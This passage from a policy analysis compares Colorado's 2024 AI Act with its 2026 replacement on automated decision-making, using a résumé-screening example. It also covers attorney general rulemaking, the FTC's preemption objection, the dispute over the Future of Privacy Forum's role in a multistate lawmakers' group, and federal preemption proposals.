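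Rice describes the attorney general's power to write rules as limited to disclosures after adverse outcomes, consumer rights and the meaning of "materially influence". The Act, like the introduced bill, also allows any rules "necessary to implement and clarify" it, and the Colorado Department of Law cites that general power in its draft rules. The error matters in practice because the August draft extended obligations to "midstream developers", according to the law blog Byte Back (2026), a subject outside the areas Rice lists.

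The chart also makes the cure period look more generous than it is. Rice writes that the attorney general must allow 60 days to cure a violation before taking any action. The Act requires this only if the attorney general considers a cure possible, and it allows him to skip the cure period for knowing or repeated violations. The provision expires on 1 January 2030.

### One rejected applicant under both laws

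Suppose a Colorado firm with 40 employees buys an off-the-shelf tool that its developer sells for scoring résumés. The firm hasn't trained the tool on its own data. A recruiter interviews only the highest-scoring applicants, and the firm rejects an applicant who scored low. Both laws would cover the decision, even on the narrow reading of employment. The table assumes that the firm met the other conditions of the 2024 exemption for small deployers.

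| | Colorado AI Act (2024) | Colorado ADMT Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Take reasonable care; document uses, data, limits, testing and safeguards; publish a statement; report discrimination to the attorney general | Describe intended and harmful uses, categories of training data and known limits; give instructions for monitoring and human review; announce material updates; keep records for three years |
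| Firm, before scoring | Take reasonable care; tell applicants about the system, its purpose and the kind of decision; pass on any suitable impact assessment from the developer | Give notice that it uses the technology and how to learn more |
| Firm, after the rejection | Give the principal reasons, the AI's contribution, and the types and sources of data; offer correction and an appeal | Within 30 days, describe the decision and the tool's role, and explain how to get more information, correct data and ask for human review; keep records for three years |
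| If the attorney general objects | Presumption of reasonable care, or an affirmative defence after a cure | Usually 60 days to cure |
| If the applicant sues under state discrimination law | Existing law applies, and the Act doesn't divide fault | Existing law applies, and the court divides fault between the firm and the developer |

If the applicant asks for more information, the firm must name the tool, its version and developer, and the categories and sources of personal data, as far as the developer has supplied them. The applicant can have a wrong employment date corrected but not the score itself, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction. To challenge a bad score, the applicant can ask for human review.

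Rice counts the small-deployer exemption among the safe harbours that the new law removed. Its removal changes very little for this firm, because the new law doesn't require anyone to perform the duties that the exemption lifted, such as the impact assessment. The firm must now keep records and meet the 30-day deadline, but it no longer has a duty of care. A firm with 60 employees benefits more, because it would have needed the full programme under the old law.

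The 2026 law leaves the applicant worse off in one respect. The 2024 law required the developer to deal with known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. The new one requires it to disclose only known risks and limitations, so a developer that never tests for bias may have nothing to report. An applicant who suspects that the tool marks down people of one ethnic group may also have no impact assessment to ask for in a lawsuit.

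The contract between the two companies would matter more than before. If the firm had instead bought shift-planning software and used it to reject applicants, the developer would not be liable under the Act's liability section, and the firm alone could be liable for the discrimination. FPF therefore advises developers to write clear specifications and deployers to keep proof that they followed them.

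### Certainty or the risk of litigation

FPF explains the revision as a choice between detailed rules in advance and liability decided afterwards. Organisations with ample resources and little tolerance for risk may prefer detailed rules, because they can check their compliance against a list of requirements. Start-ups may prefer general liability, because they would rather face the occasional lawsuit than spend scarce money preventing a liability that may never arise. Since Polis wanted to reduce burdens on start-ups, the new law relies on liability decided afterwards.

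This argument is based on incentives, and FPF doesn't support it with compliance costs or a survey of companies. It also overstates the certainty of the old law, since the presumption of reasonable care didn't protect companies in civil rights suits. FPF acknowledges that existing discrimination law applied all along. A careful company has lost a defence against the state, and perhaps some useful evidence for other cases.

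The argument about small companies is stronger for start-ups that build AI tools than for small deployers, because the 2024 exemption covered small deployers but not those start-ups.

According to FPF, labour, consumer, civil rights and privacy groups had continued to support the 2024 law because they said people need protection when AI shapes critical decisions about their lives and careers. General liability leaves much of the work to the person who was harmed, who has to suspect discrimination, find evidence and pay for a lawsuit. The new Act relies on existing discrimination law, which moves it towards what the Center for Democracy & Technology had asked of Connecticut, but it drops the impact assessments that the group had wanted independent assessors to carry out.

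Some industry groups had objected that the old law's compliance costs would fall hardest on small businesses, and the lighter law has not ended their complaints. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, commented on the attorney general's draft rules in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" doesn't bind the attorney general and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber is asking for certainty, as FPF's argument would lead us to expect of established businesses, but it also wants narrower duties and more time, so its members don't simply prefer detailed rules.

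### The rules and the FTC's objection

The Act requires the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. His office took informal comments until 13 July, and the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) submitted its own that day. *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (2026) summarises them as the organisation's position. FPF asked the state to align the scope and definition of automated decision-making technology with the Colorado Privacy Act, clarify how companies can meet both laws' transparency duties, and streamline consumer rights.

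Rice's chart had already identified one such conflict. She reads the new law as requiring deployers to tell people about their privacy rights only after an adverse decision, although the privacy law has no such limit. Rules can reduce these conflicts but not remove them all. For example, Ogletree Deakins explains that the Colorado Privacy Act generally excludes people acting as employees, while the ADMT Act deliberately includes them.

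The Colorado Attorney General's office filed draft rules on 11 August and invited comments until a hearing on 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Byte Back reports that the draft set detailed standards for "materially influences", for disclosures after an adverse outcome and for meaningful human review. A revised draft followed on 6 October. Crenshaw says it made constructive changes but argues that several provisions still go beyond the statute, and wants the obligations to start at least twelve months after the final rules.

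Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups made similar complaints on the day of the hearing, citing conflicts with existing laws and the short timetable. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified at the hearing and joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging stronger rules.

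The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had meanwhile questioned whether Colorado could enforce the law. On 1 July it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC alleged that the 2024 law made companies build ideological bias into their models, and it found "many of the same concerns" in the replacement. It suggested that Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, might preempt the new law because the law's liability provisions put pressure on developers to alter their models' outputs.

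The objection applies less to the new law than to the old one. The ADMT Act has no separate standard for algorithmic discrimination, and its liability section mostly applies Colorado's existing discrimination law and divides responsibility under it. If that creates unlawful pressure to alter outputs, the same objection could be made to applying the older statutes to AI without the Act. A proposed policy statement also doesn't suspend a state law, and Arnold & Porter advises companies to prepare to comply.

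Zweifel-Keegan's opinion column of 20 November, *A view from DC* (2026), confirms that the Act still takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that it applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits. Arnold & Porter put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

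## How far state laws fit together, and the dispute over FPF's part in aligning them

Colorado's retreat in 2026 followed a wider trend. Gluck and colleagues found that state lawmakers had already turned from broad AI frameworks to narrower laws in 2025, and that these mainly require disclosure. Industry and free-market advocates had warned that laws like Colorado's would stifle innovation. Few of the 2025 laws on particular uses of AI require companies to assess or manage risks, and those that do are lenient. Utah, for example, gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a legal defence if they keep a governance policy.

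### Shared definitions, different tests

Colorado's definitions spread further than its duties. Gluck and colleagues call them "quietly influential", because laws in Utah and Montana borrowed them, and Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas followed the same structure in laws on government agencies' AI. The duties did worse, as three bills from 2025 show:

- Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 only in a reduced version that focused on transparency, workforce training and non-consensual intimate images, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025). It did not become law.
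- Virginia's HB 2094 would have made Virginia the second state to regulate algorithmic discrimination, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March.
- Texas's HB 149 became law after its sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, had cut his original proposal heavily. Companies that comply get a presumption of reasonable care. Those that cure a violation and follow a recognised risk framework get an affirmative defence. Texas therefore kept Colorado's protections for defendants but dropped much of the compliance work that Colorado expected in return.

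Two states' laws may use the same term but cover different systems. In testimony supporting Connecticut's SB 2, EPIC (2025) said the bill defined "substantial factor" much more narrowly than Colorado's law did. Connecticut's bill required that the AI output be one that "alters the outcome" of a decision, while Colorado's law required only that it be capable of doing so.

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan that the loan officer would have refused anyway. The recommendation could have altered the decision but didn't. Connecticut's bill also covered outputs used "as a basis" for a decision, which might have included this one, but EPIC feared that companies would read the phrase to mean the sole basis. A bank that had checked its model against one state's law would have needed to check it again against the other's.

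States turned to new subjects in 2026, including chatbots. *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, a set of slides for a May talk by Rice and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), lists five states with new chatbot laws: Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan find six kinds of provision that recur across chatbot bills, such as transparency, age checks and data protection, but the bills vary widely in how many they include.

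Maryland's HB 895 and Connecticut's SB 5, which was awaiting the governor's signature at the time of the talk, both bar retailers and delivery services from using a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. Both exempt loyalty programmes and price differences that reflect costs or demand. But each relies on its own state's privacy law to define personal data, so the same pricing system could be lawful in one state and unlawful in the other. Maryland also restricts food retailers' use of data on protected groups, while Connecticut requires other businesses that set prices this way to disclose that they do so.

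The shift to disclosure makes compliance easier for companies, but its benefit to consumers is uncertain. Gluck and colleagues compare it with "notice and choice", which American privacy law has relied on since the 1970s. Under that approach, a company explains what it does with data and the customer decides whether to accept. Privacy advocates object that this puts the burden on consumers, and industry objects that requiring consent blocks harmless uses of data. Consumer and labour advocates defend disclosure, arguing that people can't use their existing rights against an AI system they don't know about.

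Gluck and colleagues leave open whether AI notices will repeat the failings of privacy notices, but the poor results of New York City's hiring law suggest they might. AI notices may also offer people no choice. A job applicant in Colorado will learn that an employer uses a scoring tool, but the new Act's rights to correction and human review apply only after a rejection.

### The multistate working group

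State lawmakers had tried to coordinate their bills in advance through the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. In October 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that it was convening an expanded group of over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, who wrote SB 2, chaired the steering committee. The announcement lists ten other committee members, including Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's law, and Capriglione of Texas. Of the eleven, seven were Democrats, three were Republicans and one was an official of California's privacy agency. Outside experts could join the open sessions, but other sessions were only for lawmakers and their staff.

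Rice described the purpose as "better communication, idea-sharing, and support among state legislators". She argued that FPF was well placed to help because it already brought together industry, academics, consumer advocates and civil society. FPF called itself a neutral facilitator and described the group as "lawmaker-led".

The group's origins matter because critics later treated it as FPF's project. In a May 2024 *Connecticut Mirror* opinion piece, Rice (2024) wrote that Maroney had convened a multistate group of policymakers. In an open letter that the IAPP published that December, more than 60 members from 32 states said they had worked together since 2022. They planned to release draft model bills by early January 2025 and stressed that a model written by some members did not imply endorsement by the rest. On this evidence, lawmakers started the group, and FPF supported and enlarged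 it.

Jules Polonetsky, FPF's chief executive, argued for shared drafting. He said that without a federal standard, a forum for finding common ground could prevent "conflicting and discordant AI laws" that would confuse consumers and burden companies. If ten states define a high-risk system the same way, a company can make one list of its systems and reuse most of its paperwork.

Privacy law offers some support for this argument. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* describes how most state privacy laws share the terms and structure of the Washington Privacy Act framework. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan summarise the result in a slide title, "The Patchwork: Bigger and the Same".

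The record of alignment is much weaker on AI. Only Colorado enacted the full model for private companies, and it repealed the law before it took effect. Maroney and Rodriguez sat on the same committee, yet Connecticut's 2025 bill set a different threshold from Colorado's law. If the shared model is bad, coordination also leads more states to copy its faults, which is roughly what FPF's critics feared.

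### The criticism and FPF's withdrawal

The criticism came from free-market research groups, chiefly the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center. On 24 January 2025 Adam Thierer of R Street challenged Polonetsky on social media about FPF's role in promoting the state bills, and Polonetsky replied that FPF was a "neutral facilitator". This account comes from *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*, an article on R Street's own website, which also reports that critics worried the bills' requirements to share information and carry out detailed assessments would slow innovation and make it harder for new companies to adopt AI.

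In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, Thierer (2025) made the full argument to Connecticut's legislators. He objected that the bill tried to prevent harms no one had yet shown to exist, and that only the largest companies could afford to comply. He argued that existing civil rights and consumer protection laws already apply to AI, so the state should enforce those and fill any gaps later. He called Colorado's law a cautionary tale and described SB 2 as modelled on it, though Colorado had taken the "substantial factor" test from Connecticut's earlier bill.

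Thierer also accused SB 2 of copying the European Union's approach. FPF had already promoted the bill in April 2024 as comparable in scale to the EU's AI Act, and Rice wrote that it drew lessons from that law. EPIC, which supported SB 2, thought that two of its exemptions came from the European text, including the one for a "narrow procedural task", and wanted to remove them because they narrowed the bill. Gluck and colleagues report civil society groups' answer that the state bills are far narrower than the EU's Act, and note that Texas and Montana adopted something like the EU's list of prohibited AI practices for government agencies with much less controversy.

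On 25 February 2025 Polonetsky announced that FPF would stop supporting the working group, because misperceptions about the group might damage trust in FPF's wider work. He denied that FPF worked to import European-style regulation, and wrote that over 90% of its funding came from the private sector. He added that FPF had played no role in the Texas bill and taken no position on it. Capriglione had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group.

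The bills were also losing ground. On 14 March Capriglione introduced his reduced version, and Youngkin's veto in Virginia followed within two weeks.

### What Senator Cruz's letter established

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky on 7 April to demand records of FPF's meetings on AI and the names of its registered lobbyists and everyone who had worked with the multistate group (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Cruz suspected that two federal grants awarded under President Biden had influenced FPF's work in the states, but he offered no evidence. Polonetsky had already written that FPF neither sought nor received grants for that work.

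Cruz's claims about FPF's public statements were better supported. In February 2024, FPF announced the grants as a way to advance Biden's executive order on AI. According to Cruz, after President Trump rescinded the order, FPF changed the announcement's title and removed its references to equity. Such changes raise a fair question about FPF's openness, but they aren't evidence that FPF wrote state bills.

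The letter relies on Rice's work at three points:

- Cruz cites a talk of hers, posted in November 2024, to show that FPF had "advocated for new state laws" on AI bias.
- He cites the October 2024 press release, which quotes her, for his statement that the group worked on model legislation. The release doesn't mention model bills, though the lawmakers' open letter does.
- He cites her written testimony of February 2024 on SB 2 to support the claim that members of the steering committee introduced bills "to address FPF priorities".

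The testimony is poor evidence for that last claim. Rice was commenting on a bill that Connecticut's legislature was already considering, so her testimony shows that FPF took part in the debate, but not whose priorities Maroney followed when he wrote the bill.

Cruz also lists the Virginia, Texas and Colorado measures as "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance". Only Colorado's was law at the time, and he gives no source for the claim that FPF assisted. With Capriglione on the steering committee, some indirect influence on the Texas bill is plausible, but nothing in the letter contradicts FPF's denial that it helped draft the bill.

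### How neutral FPF was

The evidence mostly suggests that FPF ran a fair discussion, as a neutral facilitator should. The group invited consumer-side critics of the bills. In January 2025, a lawyer from EPIC (2025) spoke to the group about the Connecticut and Texas proposals and urged lawmakers to close loopholes and let individuals sue. However, the sessions were closed, which limits what outsiders can verify, and Cruz complained that FPF refused to name members beyond the steering committee.

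It is harder to argue that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) was neutral about the bills themselves. After Connecticut's Senate passed the first version of SB 2 on 24 April 2024, Rice called it "a groundbreaking step towards comprehensive AI regulation" in FPF's *Setting the Stage*, and said FPF looked forward to continuing to work with Maroney to "build upon and refine this framework".

Her opinion piece two weeks later went further. She called new rules for companies' use of AI "as inevitable as they are necessary" and SB 2 "meticulously crafted". She wrote that Connecticut could set national standards by "embracing SB 2". She acknowledged that some people would find the bill too strict and others too weak, and that businesses would need help to comply, but she ended by asking whether the state would "seize its opportunity". She signed the piece with her FPF title.

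Most readers would take that as support for the bill, whether or not FPF had formally endorsed it. Five months later FPF presented itself as the neutral convenor of a group whose chairman had written the same bill. Cruz's letter doesn't mention the opinion piece, which is better evidence for his case than the testimony he cites.

Rice supported SB 2, but consumer groups thought the bills too weak, so her support doesn't mean that FPF was working for the strictest possible regulation. According to the article on R Street's site, these groups objected that the bills waived requirements when there was "sufficient human review", which invited rubber-stamping. The bills also limited private lawsuits. Workday, a software company then facing a discrimination claim over its hiring tool, endorsed the working group's efforts. Consumer Reports wanted a tighter definition in SB 2 so that businesses couldn't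 sidestep it. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #5* (2025) described a "silver lining" to the Virginia veto, because the bill was "an extremely weak version" that would have set a dangerous standard.

FPF is best described as even-handed between the parties and open to different interests, but in favour of a moderate form of state regulation. It could point to criticism from both directions as a sign of balance, but supporting a compromise is still taking a position. Rice argued publicly for the combination in Connecticut's 2024 bill, which included a duty of care and impact assessments but left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

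### Federal preemption

Congress could end the patchwork by overriding state laws, as Cruz prefers. A Republican proposal in 2025 would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, later reduced to five. Senators voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the ban would have blocked at least 200 laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). That estimate is much broader than FPF's count of 20 laws for 2025 because it includes subjects such as deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. An attempt to revive the ban through the annual defence bill failed in late 2025.

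President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. StateScoop reported that a November draft would create a task force to challenge state AI rules in court and would limit federal funding for states that enforced them. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan stress that the order "does not itself preempt state AI laws". The order can direct government lawyers to sue, but a state law stays in force unless a court blocks it.

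In May they reported no movement from the task force. The federal government had still acted the month before, when the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law.

Several proposals in Congress would go further than the order, and they would affect different state laws. The SECURE Data Act, a general privacy bill that House Republicans released in April 2026, would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. FPF says this could override state privacy laws, Illinois's law on biometric data and California's rules for data brokers, but that courts would have to settle the question state by state.

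The bill matters for AI because several states regulate automated decisions through their privacy laws. It would let people opt out of profiling that leads to a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. But it lacks the right to contest some adverse profiling decisions, which Connecticut and Minnesota grant, and it doesn't require impact assessments. If courts read "relates to" broadly, residents of those two states could lose that right without a replacement. Rules on hiring might survive, since the bill doesn't cover people acting in an employment context. FPF makes a similar point about California's privacy law, which protects employees' data.

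A draft House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is aimed at AI developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported its release in June. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Under that wording, California's and New York's frontier model laws look most likely to be blocked. Most of the Colorado ADMT Act would probably survive because it concerns how companies use AI on people, though developers might challenge the documentation duties the Act places on them.

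In the Senate, Cruz has been negotiating with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the draft, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws it would override.

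The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump's opposition to regulation was another obstacle.

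Rice's own comments on preemption are mostly descriptive. She and Zweifel-Keegan summarise the SECURE Data Act as having "strong preemption" and no right for individuals to sue, and they place it at the minimal end of the states' consensus on privacy. They advise companies, "Don't count on a federal uniform standard", a forecast that implies no view on whether such a standard would be good.

FPF's analysis calls a comprehensive federal privacy law "long overdue" but doesn't argue that such a law should override state laws. EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* argues that weak rules with broad preemption are worse than no federal law. Rice does not appear to have taken a public position on the 2025 moratorium, the merits of the executive order, or the House and Senate drafts.
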